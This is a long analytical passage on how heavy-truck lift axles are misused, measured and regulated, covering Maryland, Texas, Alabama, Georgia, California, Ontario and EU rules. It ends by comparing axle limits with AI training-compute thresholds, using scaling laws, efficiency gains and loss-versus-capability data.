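In Maryland, where tolls depended on the number of axles, some drivers of four-axle dump trucks also raised one axle before the toll booth to pay less.

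### How many trucks have lift axles

*Highway Considerations from the Use of Liftable Axles by Heavy Trucks* (Billing, 1993) found lift axles on a quarter to a third of all heavy trucks in central and eastern Canada, and on most of those that hauled the heaviest loads.

Lift axles are rarer in Texas. Walton's team drove along highways and noted the type of passing trucks, the number of axles and whether any lift axles were up. With 24-hour video from traffic-counting sites, they collected data on 53,519 trucks. They estimated that about 6,600 of the state's 71,172 registered dump trucks, or 9 percent, had four to seven axles on a single frame, an arrangement that usually includes lift axles. Their earlier estimate, based on counts at quarries, concrete plants, landfills and similar sites, was about 19 percent. Trucks with lift axles probably visit such sites more often than other dump trucks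 do, so counting only there would overstate their share.

### How much weight lowered axles carry

In Maryland, Fu and Moffatt used a year of records from weigh-in-motion sensors, which measure axle weights as trucks drive over them. The typical dump truck described earlier had 12,559 pounds on its lift axle, about 8,000 less than on each drive axle. That was legal, since Maryland required at least 10,000 pounds on the lift axle of a truck in that weight range. But under a fourth-power law, the truck's three rear axles did about 25 percent more damage than if they had shared the load equally.

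Trucks above the 70,000-pound limit were less likely to carry the required load on the lift axle. The monthly counts from June 2009 to June 2010 add up to 1,417 overweight dump trucks. Of these, 566 (40 percent) carried less than the required load on the lift axle and 413 (29 percent) carried more.

Lift axles in Texas carried even less. Walton and colleagues analyzed police weighing records for 1,472 four-axle dump trucks and found an average of about 8,100 pounds on the lift axle and 18,700 on each drive axle. Alabama requires a lift axle to carry at least half as much as the axle next to it, and the average Texas truck would have failed that test. On 52 six-axle dump trucks, the three lift axles together carried about 19,000 pounds, less than either drive axle carried alone. These averages may not represent ordinary traffic, because Texas police tend to weigh trucks they suspect are overloaded.

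A lift axle's limited capacity, as well as low pressure, can cause the imbalance. Most lift axles have one tire at each end instead of two, and many are built to carry less weight than a drive axle. Fu and Moffatt mention models from one manufacturer with capacities of 10,000 and 13,500 pounds. An operator who fits one of these can't give it an equal share of a heavy load without exceeding its rating. The unequal loading then comes from the choice of axle and from a rule that counts a low-capacity axle as a full one.

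Roadside inspections provide more direct evidence about pressure. In February and March 2011, Maryland State Police crews inspected 531 trucks with lift axles, nearly all of them four-axle dump trucks. They recorded 33 cases of incorrect air pressure, about 6 percent of the trucks, but only four violations of the rules on operating the axle, such as failing to lower it when the truck was fully loaded. Fu and Moffatt added four more violations whose records were unclear, for a total of eight, or about 2 percent.

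However, inspections probably miss many raised axles, because a driver who sees a police crew ahead can lower the axle with a switch in the cab. To correct the pressure, the driver has to stop and get out, because Maryland requires the pressure control to be outside the cab. The crews also worked near permanent weigh stations, where drivers have the most reason to lower the axle, and some of the trucks they stopped were empty. Their results suggest that low pressure is a real problem, but can't show that it is more common than driving with the axle up.

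### How often loaded trucks run with the axle up

Fu and Moffatt's sample of Maryland weigh-in-motion records can't be used to count trucks that wrongly keep a lift axle raised, although the sensors were on an ordinary state road. They selected trucks that the system had classified as having four or more axles. A raised axle doesn't touch the sensors, so a four-axle truck with its lift axle up is classified as a three-axle truck and left out of the sample. In their chart of loaded trucks, even the lightest lift axles carry several thousand pounds. Such trucks were on the road, since a camera at the site photographed a dump truck with its lift axle up when it should have been down.

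The same difficulty affects the Texas data. Walton and colleagues warn that weigh-in-motion records don't show whether an axle can be lifted. Their roadside observers could see raised axles but could describe a truck's load only when it was visible, and it is hard to tell from a passing car whether a mixer's drum is full. The team used these observations to estimate how many trucks of each type were operating, not how often loaded ones had an axle up.

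The most specific estimate comes from a study of four bridges in Alabama. On average, 25 percent of the four-axle trucks with a lift axle had it up while loaded, according to an account on the trade website Road Traffic Technology. The state transportation department was worried about an exemption in its weight law, and in 2018 it hired Cestel, which sells weigh-in-motion equipment, to find out whether truckers were using lift axles properly. Cestel attached sensors to the undersides of the bridges, which were near quarries and other industrial sites, and monitored each for a month. The sensors measured how the bridge strained as a truck crossed, and drivers didn't know they were there.

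Hidden sensors are a major advantage over police inspections, because drivers had no reason to lower the axle for them. But the 25 percent figure has several weaknesses:

- Cestel chose the bridges because trucks with lift axles used them heavily, so the average describes four busy hauling routes and not the whole state.
- The figure appears to be a share of all four-axle trucks, including empty ones. If half were empty, 25 percent of the total would be half of the loaded trucks.
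- A bridge sensor detects only three axles when the lift axle is up. The account doesn't explain how Cestel distinguished these trucks from ordinary three-axle ones.
- It gives two different overloading rates, 13.8 and 30.2 percent, for the same site.

Some of those trucks may also have been legal. Alabama's exemption relaxed the 20,000-pound single-axle limit for certain trucks working within 50 miles of their base, if their total weight was legal. A driver covered by it might have been able to raise the lift axle without breaking any weight limit, though this would still have caused the extra damage to the road.

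The Alabama and Maryland figures therefore measure different things. Maryland's 2 percent is the share of trucks that police caught breaking operating rules, mostly near weigh stations, while Alabama's 25 percent is the share that hidden sensors recorded as loaded with the axle up. Driving loaded with the axle up is probably much more common on some hauling routes than inspections suggest, but neither study gives a reliable rate for trucks in general.

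### What weight records can't show about intent

A sensor that records 24,000 pounds on each drive axle does not show why the lift axle was up. The driver may have been saving tires or may have forgotten to lower it after a turn, or a valve may have broken. Low pressure could likewise come from a deliberate adjustment, a leak or a workshop mistake.

People who work with these trucks explain the misuse differently. Berg blames "unscrupulous truckers" who think they are saving money on tires. Major Chris Nordloh, a Texas police official responsible for truck enforcement, told Walton's team that drivers sometimes forget to raise or lower the axle. Billing concluded from Canadian weigh-in-motion data that, where lift axles are widespread, pavement wear seems to depend significantly on how drivers behave as well as on how much freight they carry. That supports the idea that misuse matters, but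 it doesn't show whether the drivers are careless or dishonest.

Walton and colleagues argue that overloading makes no economic sense for truck owners, who risk fines, lawsuits and expensive repairs. At the Austin paving project, where nobody weighed the trucks, they saw every driver lower the lift axles even though the loads were below the legal limit, so the drivers clearly weren't doing it to pass a weight check. But this was one site, with researchers present. The economic argument is also weaker against raising an axle on a truck whose total weight is legal than against overloading, because the operator saves on tires while the public pays for most of the road damage.

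Lift axles got their bad name from drivers who lower them for the scale and raise them afterwards, but the evidence is thinnest for this practice. The national review behind Fu and Moffatt's "not uncommon" describes it as a known enforcement problem, but neither the Maryland study nor the Alabama one measured it. The Texas quarry weighs every truck with its axles down before it leaves, so its records don't cover what drivers do a few miles later. To measure the practice, researchers would have to weigh the same trucks twice, first at a scale the driver expects and then farther along the road at one the driver doesn't know about. Even then, one raised axle could be an oversight, though it would be much harder to excuse a driver who lowered it for every scale and raised it after each one.

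## How road authorities changed the rules and check compliance

Road authorities have tried to control heavy trucks by limiting the load on groups of axles as well as on single axles, regulating lift axles, and encouraging operators to replace them with a different kind of axle. Truck owners adapted to each change, and some of their adaptations led to the next rule.

### Limits on groups of axles

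A truck could satisfy a single-axle limit by spreading a very heavy load over many axles close together. The pavement might withstand this, but a short stretch of bridge would carry all the axles at once. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Congress enacted the bridge formula in 1975 to limit a vehicle's weight in relation to its length. Pavement Interactive explains that a truck that meets the formula will not strain a bridge beyond the critical values for a standard design vehicle, an imaginary truck that engineers use in their calculations.

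The formula, W = 500 × [L × N / (N − 1) + 12N + 36], applies to every group of two or more consecutive axles, where L is the group's length in feet and N is its number of axles. *Bridge Formula Weights Calculator* points out that a truck can therefore violate the formula even when its single axles, tandems and gross weight are all legal.

Take a five-axle tractor-trailer with 51 feet between its first and last axles. For the whole truck, the formula gives:

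500 × [51 × 5/4 + 12 × 5 + 36] = 79,875 pounds, which rounds to 80,000

If the last four axles span 36 feet, the formula allows them 66,000 pounds. The tandem limit alone would allow 68,000 pounds, because the four axles form two tandems that can carry 34,000 pounds each. The formula requires a span of 39 feet for that weight, but federal law makes an exception and allows it at 36 feet or more.

Adding one axle to a group of N axles, without making the group longer, raises the allowed weight by:

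500 × [12 − L / (N × (N − 1))] pounds

For the 20-foot, three-axle truck in the previous section, this comes to about 4,300 pounds, or 4,500 after rounding. The formula includes the number of axles but not the weight each one carries. A lift axle carrying 5,000 pounds therefore adds as much to the allowance as one carrying 15,000, as long as the truck meets the other limits.

This made lift axles attractive. Berg reports that a truck without a trailer needs six or seven axles to carry what a tractor-trailer can carry on five, because it is so much shorter. Ohio dump truck operators fit three or sometimes four pushers, which makes the truck long and awkward to turn around. *Why a Steerable Lift Axle is the Right Fit*, a guide from the manufacturer Hendrickson, lists an additional gross load of 39,600 pounds for three lift axles in Ohio or Virginia. That figure is three times each axle's 13,200-pound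 rating, and Hendrickson sells lift axles, so it is best read as an upper limit.

### Leaving the lift axle out of the count

Georgia removed the incentive to add lift axles by excluding those made after July 1978 from the calculation of a truck's allowed gross weight, according to the statute reproduced in Justia's *Weight of vehicle and load*. On roads other than Interstates, a four-axle truck may weigh 70,000 pounds. If one of the four is an excluded lift axle, the truck's limit is the three-axle allowance of 3 × 20,340, or 61,020 pounds. The typical Maryland dump truck, at 67,669 pounds, would be more than 6,600 pounds over that limit.

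Lowering a lift axle next to the drive axles doesn't raise the tandem limit either. Georgia defines a tandem as two or more consecutive axles within 18 feet, excluding the steering axle, and limits the whole group to 40,680 pounds.

Operators who gain no extra payload from a lift axle have little reason to fit one and then misuse it, but they also lose the incentive to use one properly, which would reduce road wear. Georgia still has heavy freight to move, and the state allows 46,000 pounds on a tandem for loads such as fresh concrete, forest products and construction aggregates. Under the fourth-power law, that tandem does about 63 percent more damage than one at the ordinary limit.

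Haulers also have reason to ask for the lift-axle credit back. A committee version of the Georgia General Assembly's truck-weight bill, *H. B. 189* (2023), would have removed the ban on counting lift axles for some kinds of freight. The law that passed kept the ban but temporarily let haulers of farm and forest products, among others, exceed their weight limits by up to 10 percent.

### Requiring an equal share of the load

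Another approach is to count the lift axle only if it carries its share of the weight. California adopted this rule in July 1999 for trucks with permits to exceed the normal weight limits. The state's permit program had not previously recognized lift axles, although trucks within the normal limits had used them for more than 30 years, so the rule relaxed the law as well as tightening it.

The state memo *Lift Axles* (Haq, 1999) requires every axle in the group to have the same suspension system and to carry within 10 percent of the group's average axle weight. Caltrans (1990), the state transportation department, had already required certified axle weights within 10 percent of the average for some trailers with leaf springs.

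The Maryland truck would fail. Its three rear axles carry an average of 17,929 pounds, so each would have to carry between 16,136 and 19,722 pounds. The lift axle carries 12,559 pounds, and the other two each carry over 20,000.

Ten percent is a fairly strict tolerance. With three axles, the most uneven legal split is 90, 100 and 110 percent of the average load, which by the fourth-power law does only 4 percent more damage than an equal split.

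The suspension test keeps the loads even between weighings. California's permit manual requires air suspensions to have a common air supply, without valves that could alter the flow between the bags. The operator then can't reduce the pressure on one axle alone, and equal pressure puts equal force on each axle if the bags and their mountings are alike. But a common air supply can't equalize the load once the lift axle is off the ground, so the memo also requires the lift controls to be outside the cab, where the driver can't reach them while driving.

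Ontario has a similar rule for truck and trailer designs that qualify for its higher weight limits. The Government of Ontario's *Vehicle Weights and Dimensions* (2005), a regulation since amended many times, requires the self-steering axle on many trailers to carry a load within 500 kilograms (1,100 pounds) of the fixed axles' average. The extra axle on one truck design has a lower target of about a third of the weight on the pair of drive axles, or two-thirds of the weight on each.

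Operators may also carry less if the axles share the load unequally. For one common trailer with a self-steering axle and a closely spaced tandem, the Government of Ontario's *Vehicle Weights and Dimensions* (2019), an amendment to the regulation, sets limits of 9,000 kilograms on the self-steering axle and 18,000 on the tandem if the axles share the load equally. Otherwise, the limits fall to 7,500 and 15,000, a total reduction of 4,500 kilograms, or nearly 10,000 pounds.

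### Who or what controls the axle

Some states focused on the controls for lift axles. For vehicles from model year 1999 onward, the Iowa Legislature's *Retractable axles* (1997) requires the pressure control to be out of the driver's reach while the vehicle is moving, but lets the driver keep the switch that raises and lowers the axle. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature makes the same distinction between the two controls. Maryland State Police's *Lift Axle Regulations for Class “C” inspection* also requires that officers be able to see and reach the pressure control.

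| Place | Control for raising and lowering | Control for air pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa, from model year 1999 | May be within the driver's reach | Out of reach while driving |
| Wisconsin, from model year 1998 | May be in the cab | Outside the cab |
| Maryland dump trucks | May be in the cab | Outside, on the passenger side |
| California, overweight permits | Outside the cab | Outside the cab |
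| Ontario, qualifying trucks | Outside or automatic, with exceptions | Outside, for use only beyond Ontario |

British Columbia goes further in restricting pressure controls. According to CVSE (2014), the province's truck enforcement agency, drivers need a permit to operate a truck with a control that varies the weight on an axle, with certain exceptions. One exception covers concrete mixers with a manual control beside the axle, though the switch that turns the booster axle on and off is generally still in the cab.

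Moving only the pressure control out of the cab makes it harder to run with too little weight on the lift axle, but the driver can still raise the axle completely. If both controls are outside and the axle can't steer, the driver must either drag the wheels sideways through a tight corner or get out twice, once to raise the axle and once to lower it. A driver with many tight corners ahead may leave the axle up.

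The European Union requires lift axles to come down automatically, rather than leaving the decision to the driver. Under Regulation 2021/535 (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2025), a lift axle must lower when the nearest axles in its group, or the truck's front axle, reach their maximum permitted weight. A related requirement covers axles that stay on the ground but carry a variable load. Manufacturers calculate a vehicle's weight distribution with the lift axles down, and the automatic system keeps them down on the road when the truck is fully loaded.

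*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1230/2012* (2012) had already used the same wording, and Commercial Motor's *New Law on Lift Axles* describes a British requirement that lift axles lower automatically on vehicles first used from January 2002.

The EU lets drivers exceed the normal drive-axle limit by up to 30 percent when they need to maneuver or need more grip to start on a slippery surface, if the manufacturer's rating allows it. They use a special control to shift weight onto the drive axle, and the lift axle must come down again before the truck reaches 30 kilometers per hour (19 miles per hour). Under the fourth-power law, a 30 percent overload nearly triples the damage, but only over a short distance.

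Automatic lowering prevents illegal overloads but not all avoidable wear. If two drive axles are just under their limit, the lift axle can legally stay up. By the fourth-power calculation used earlier, those two axles then do about 3.4 times as much damage as three would under the same total load. The system also gives operators a reason to tamper with its sensors or valves. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect it against tampering but sets no specific test of that protection.

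### Ontario's change to self-steering axles

Ontario's limit of 140,000 pounds led manufacturers to build trailers with widely spaced axles, some of which the driver had to raise at intersections. Billing and Patten simulated such trailers on a computer in *Performance of Infrastructure-Friendly Vehicles* (2003), a study for the province's transportation ministry. None of the existing designs they examined could turn with its lift axles down. With the axles raised and a load placed high on the trailer, all failed the standard for rollover resistance.

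Drivers had to overload the remaining axles to get around a corner, so stricter enforcement alone could not have fixed the problem. The province instead promoted self-steering axles, which can stay down in a turn, so drivers have much less need for a switch in the cab.

The *Ontario VWD Public Guidebook* (2024) describes a four-phase reform between 2000 and July 2011. The first phase reduced the weight allowed on older three-axle trailers and introduced designs with one self-steering axle ahead of two or three fixed ones. The second reduced the allowance for certain dump trailers, and the third covered trailers with more axles. To give owners time to adjust, Ontario let some large trailers built before 2006 use an older set of weight tables until 2016.

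Billing and Patten's simulations support the new designs, with some reservations. The trailer with one self-steering axle and three fixed ones met all but two standards. At highway speed, it strayed 2 to 5 centimeters farther from the tractor's path than the standard allows. Its friction demand, the grip that the tractor's drive wheels need in a tight turn, was also too high, at the upper end of the range for trailers with three fixed axles. None of the proposed larger trailers met every standard. Those with a self-steering axle at the back could become unstable, so the researchers recommended locking that axle straight at highway speed. Ontario's regulation now requires an automatic lock above 60 kilometers per hour (37 miles per hour) on two such designs.

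Many trucking companies reported satisfactory results, sometimes after learning to lubricate the moving parts and keep the steering aligned. Others complained of heavy tire wear or wheels that could not turn far enough. Drivers generally found the trailers easier to handle, and many didn't mind losing the cab control. Log trucks and some trailers that unload from the bottom were still hard to convert in 2003.

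Some of the exceptions in the current regulation reflect these difficulties. Trucks designed for raw forest products may keep cab controls. Newer trucks of other types may have an "Emergency Lift Axle Override" for the self-steering axle, which turns on the hazard lights and works only up to 60 kilometers per hour. The override must lower the axle when the truck stops or after three minutes, whichever comes first, so a truck can travel up to 3 kilometers with the axle up. The regulation doesn't limit how often a driver may use the override, but the flashing lights make repeated use easy to notice.

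Trailers that cross into Michigan needed another compromise because Michigan's rules favor different axle arrangements. Billing and Patten proposed adding two "invisible" lift axles for use in Michigan. Ontario's regulation allows these extra axles if they stay raised in Ontario. They can legally be raised there because the other axles must be able to carry the load without them.

In 2019 Ontario also ended the need for special permits for trailers with "smart" lift axles, according to Trucknews' *Ontario updates SPIF rules*. Movin' Out's *MTO Approves Reg Change for Smart Lift Axles on Trailers* reports that the trucking industry had wanted the change and that the Ontario Trucking Association had worked on it with the ministry. A smart axle rises automatically, and only if the remaining axles will be within their limits. It comes down when the trailer is parked, the tractor's power is off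 or the system fails. An officer who weighs a parked trailer will therefore find every axle down and can't tell from the scale alone how the system behaves on the road.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of pavement wear for Ontario's reform. Billing and Patten simulated how trucks handle, and wrote before the later phases took effect. The case that the reform protected roads therefore rests on the physics of load sharing and on how many operators switched to the new designs and kept their axles working properly.

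### Weighing trucks

All these rules depend on someone checking the trucks. A well-maintained fixed scale is accurate to within a fraction of a percent, but officers have to staff it. Drivers of overweight trucks can avoid it by taking another road, waiting until the station closes or relying on warnings from other drivers, and a driver with a raised lift axle can lower it.

Police crews can set up portable scales where drivers don't expect them. These scales are usually flat pads that go under the wheels, and are somewhat less accurate than fixed scales. A pad raises the wheel on it, which can shift weight between nearby axles, so crews try to keep all the axles in a group level. Portable weighing is also slow, so a crew can check only a small share of passing trucks.

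Weigh-in-motion covers far more traffic but is less accurate, because the sensor measures the force of a tire for only an instant, when the truck may be bouncing. The main US standard for the equipment, ASTM E1318, has several grades. For a common grade used to collect traffic data, 95 percent of readings must be within 20 percent of the true weight for a single axle, 15 percent for a group of axles and 10 percent for the whole truck. A stricter grade, used to select trucks to weigh again on a fixed scale, narrows those margins to 15, 10 and 6 percent.

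With a 15 percent error, a tandem carrying exactly 34,000 pounds could register anywhere from 28,900 to 39,100. A fine based on that reading alone could punish a driver whose truck was legal unless the authority allowed a wide tolerance, so officers generally use the sensors to decide which trucks to stop. The error matters less for detecting a raised lift axle. Raising the axle on the Maryland truck increases the load on the rear pair by 30 percent, which is enough to show up in most readings. But if the driver lowers it before reaching the fixed scale, the second weighing won't confirm the violation.

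New York City issues fines directly from sensor readings on part of the Brooklyn–Queens Expressway. The city's transportation department reports that the number of overweight vehicles there has fallen by more than 60 percent since enforcement began in late 2023. This is strong evidence that drivers respond when detection is nearly certain, though a count on one road can't show how many switched to another route.

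Weighing equipment on the truck could check its load wherever it goes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1213* (2019) covers such equipment, defining it as equipment that can determine a vehicle's total weight or its axle weight. The choice between the two matters for trucks with lift axles, because a device that reports only the total would not show the extra load on the other axles when the lift axle goes up.

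### Fines and charges

How much a fine affects an operator's decision depends on its size and the chance of having to pay it. Georgia's basic rate is 5 cents for each excess pound, so a truck 4,000 pounds over the limit would face a $200 fine. If police caught such a truck on one trip in 50, the average cost would be $4 a trip, and an operator who earned more than that from the extra two tons would still profit from overloading. The 2023 committee bill proposed 10 cents a pound for trucks above 93,000 pounds and 15 cents above 98,000.

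A fine charged at a flat rate per pound also rises more slowly than the damage. If an axle is 4,000 pounds over Georgia's 20,340-pound limit, the fine is twice as large as for an axle 2,000 pounds over, but the extra damage is about 2.3 times as large under the fourth-power law. Georgia also doesn't treat an overweight axle as a violation if the driver makes the truck legal by shifting its load.

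Authorities also need a reason to enforce the law. News From The States' *Georgia lawmakers play the heavy, raising weight limits for big-rig cargo* reports that the 2023 law let local police cite overweight trucks but sent the fines to the state. One legislator called the bill "toothless". Local forces would pay for weighing trucks without receiving the revenue.

A government could charge every truck for the wear it causes, instead of setting a limit and fining those who exceed it. Small, Winston and Evans argued in *Road Work* for charges based on axle weight and distance. Some existing charges partly follow this approach. Oregon charges heavy trucks by the mile at a rate that depends on their weight, and trucks above 80,000 pounds pay less if they have more axles. New Zealand's distance charges also depend on a vehicle's weight class and axle arrangement.

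Suppose a government charged 10 cents per mile for each ESAL. On asphalt, the Maryland dump truck counts as 2.0 ESALs with its lift axle down and 6.5 with it up, so the charge for a 20-mile trip would be $4 with the axle down and $13 with it up. The driver would have a reason to keep the axle down for the whole trip, even where the truck was within every legal limit.

To charge this way, the government would need a record of the weight on each axle throughout the trip. A charge based on the number of axles fitted to the truck would give the operator the discount whether the lift axle was down or up. Tolls based on the number of axles touching the road encourage drivers to raise an axle, and some drivers in Maryland did so to pay less. A precise charge would also have to vary by road, since the same truck can do far more costly damage on a thin local road than on an Interstate.

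## How well training compute predicts capability and risk

An axle-load limit relies on one relationship, between load and road wear, while a compute threshold relies on three. More compute should lower a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A lower loss should make the model more capable, and greater capability should increase the risk it poses. If any of these relationships is weak or changes over time, compute becomes a poorer guide to harm, even if the developer has counted it correctly.

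### The debate in 2024

Much of Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for compute thresholds was practical. Compute is known early and is easy to calculate, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the total without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly spares small developers.

They also argued that a compute threshold is hard to cheat. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under it will generally get a less capable and less risky model. This would be an advantage over axle limits, since a driver who raises a lift axle still delivers the whole load. But the argument holds only for a given model design and training method, and developers keep improving both.

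Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and shifting, so a threshold could soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but had paid too little attention to the use of thresholds as a first filter. Both sides accepted that compute is a crude guide to risk.

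Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly training compute would become a worse proxy. Heim and Koessler thought the change might be gradual. Both papers came out before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and most of the useful evidence dates from after that release.

### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that actually came:

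loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one-half, and 1.39 if it always gives one-quarter. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 4 in these examples. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

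The relationship between compute and loss is the best understood of the three. Researchers call it a scaling law. Kaplan had worked on an early version at OpenAI with Sam McCandlish, now also at Anthropic, and others. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they found that loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of compute, if the developer chooses the size of the model well and has enough data:

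new loss / old loss ≈ (new compute / old compute)^−0.05

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and training with ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss by about 11 percent. A 10 percent increase in compute lowers the loss by only about half a percent, whereas a 10 percent increase in axle load does 46 percent more road damage under the fourth-power law.

A small error in counting compute therefore matters much less than a small error in weighing an axle. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that the exact counting method wasn't critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Two models on either side of a compute threshold may be nearly identical, so the threshold can meaningfully separate models only when their compute differs by a large factor.

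Like the fourth-power law, a scaling law is a curve that researchers fitted to experimental results. It describes what happens when a developer adds compute without changing the training method.

### A threshold that drifts

Developers don't keep the method the same. They find better model designs, cleaner data and more effective ways to train, so each year they need less compute to reach a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At a steady rate:

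compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 6^t

The table shows how this affects a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column uses a threefold yearly gain to show how much the result depends on the estimate.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, sixfold yearly gain | FLOP needed, threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
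| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls from California's threshold to below the EU's in about 15 months. At the threefold rate, this takes about 25 months. The gain is an average and probably varies by capability, but even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

The relation between axle load and pavement damage changes far more slowly than the relation between training compute and capability. The pavement exponent is disputed, but for a given road it will be about the same next year. Even the rise in tire pressures after the Road Test took a quarter of a century. If the axle load needed to cause a given amount of damage fell as fast as the compute needed to reach a given capability, an axle of about 3,300 pounds would do as much damage next year as a 20,000-pound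 axle does today, and the year after, an axle of about 560 pounds would.

A developer who needs less compute because of a better method isn't evading the threshold. The count is accurate, and the developer would want the savings even if no threshold existed. Heim and Koessler likewise describe efficiency gains as "an incremental progression of techniques rather than an active circumvention". Road authorities move a lift axle's controls out of the cab or hide sensors under a bridge because a driver can make a truck look less damaging than it is. Such measures can't help when the compute count is accurate but the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model.

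How serious the drift is depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability fails as soon as developers can build that ability using less compute than the threshold. One meant to catch the most capable models of the day can last longer, because leading developers may use efficiency gains to build even more capable models. With compute growing fourfold a year, the best models would stay above a fixed threshold even as older abilities became possible below it.

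### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

For a while, leading models seemed likely to stay above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to pass it soon. It also warned that efficiency gains could let developers train more capable and riskier models below the threshold.

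On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan's article that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases much less. These included some that had advanced the frontier of what any model could do. Outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's compute. McCandlish discussed the disclosure publicly the same day, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reports that he confirmed the figure includes post-training, so reinforcement learning was counted.

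Kaplan explains that better methods have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. This fits the growth rates given above, which show a sixfold gain from methods and a fourfold gain from compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

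He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with more chips can try more ideas and find better methods sooner. Its total supply of compute may therefore be a good predictor of how capable its models will be, even if the training compute counted for any one model isn't.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP, as he guesses they did. In that case, California's threshold would still cover the top of Anthropic's range but miss other models that had advanced the frontier when they came out. Nesov also estimates that if the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using the newest methods would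 still need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that the frontier may be close to the threshold rather than far below it.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's remarks, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the company described as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic's recommendation has some credibility because the company expects to be among those most affected, though McCandlish's remark also promotes its skill at training.

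Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside. Before Anthropic's statement, anyone using outside estimates to judge how well a 10^26 threshold was working would probably have thought it covered more Claude models than it did.

### From loss to capability

To compare loss with capability, researchers need a single measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic has its own version, and Kaplan's article gives the scores and pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. The table shows four Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 and three that it had kept for internal use, in order of loss.

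| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of these seven models, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse. For one company's models from a single year, loss is a very good guide to capability.

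Kaplan also gives examples where the relationship breaks down:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127.0 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.0 |

The losses of the Claude models can't be compared with those of the OpenAI models, because each company measures loss on its own material. Even within each company, loss and scores didn't always move together. The three Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their scores rose by 10.5 points, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so someone judging by loss alone would have worried more about GPT-4.5.

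Pretraining loss predicts how capable a model is when pretraining ends, but not how much the developer will improve it afterwards, mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning heavily to teach o1 and o3 to work through problems step by step.

Pretraining loss and capability can improve at different rates, so no fixed formula converts one into the other. 机器之心 reports that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, while scores on the capability index had not sped up nearly as much. In 2024 and 2025, capability rose without much change in loss.

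### What an operation buys

This matters to a compute threshold mainly because, according to Epoch AI, an operation spent on teaching a model to reason has recently added much more capability than one spent on pretraining. A compute count can include reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss can't reflect, but it gives every operation the same weight.

Its main example compares GPT-4o with o1. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could receive 10 percent more training compute and still be just below the EU threshold.

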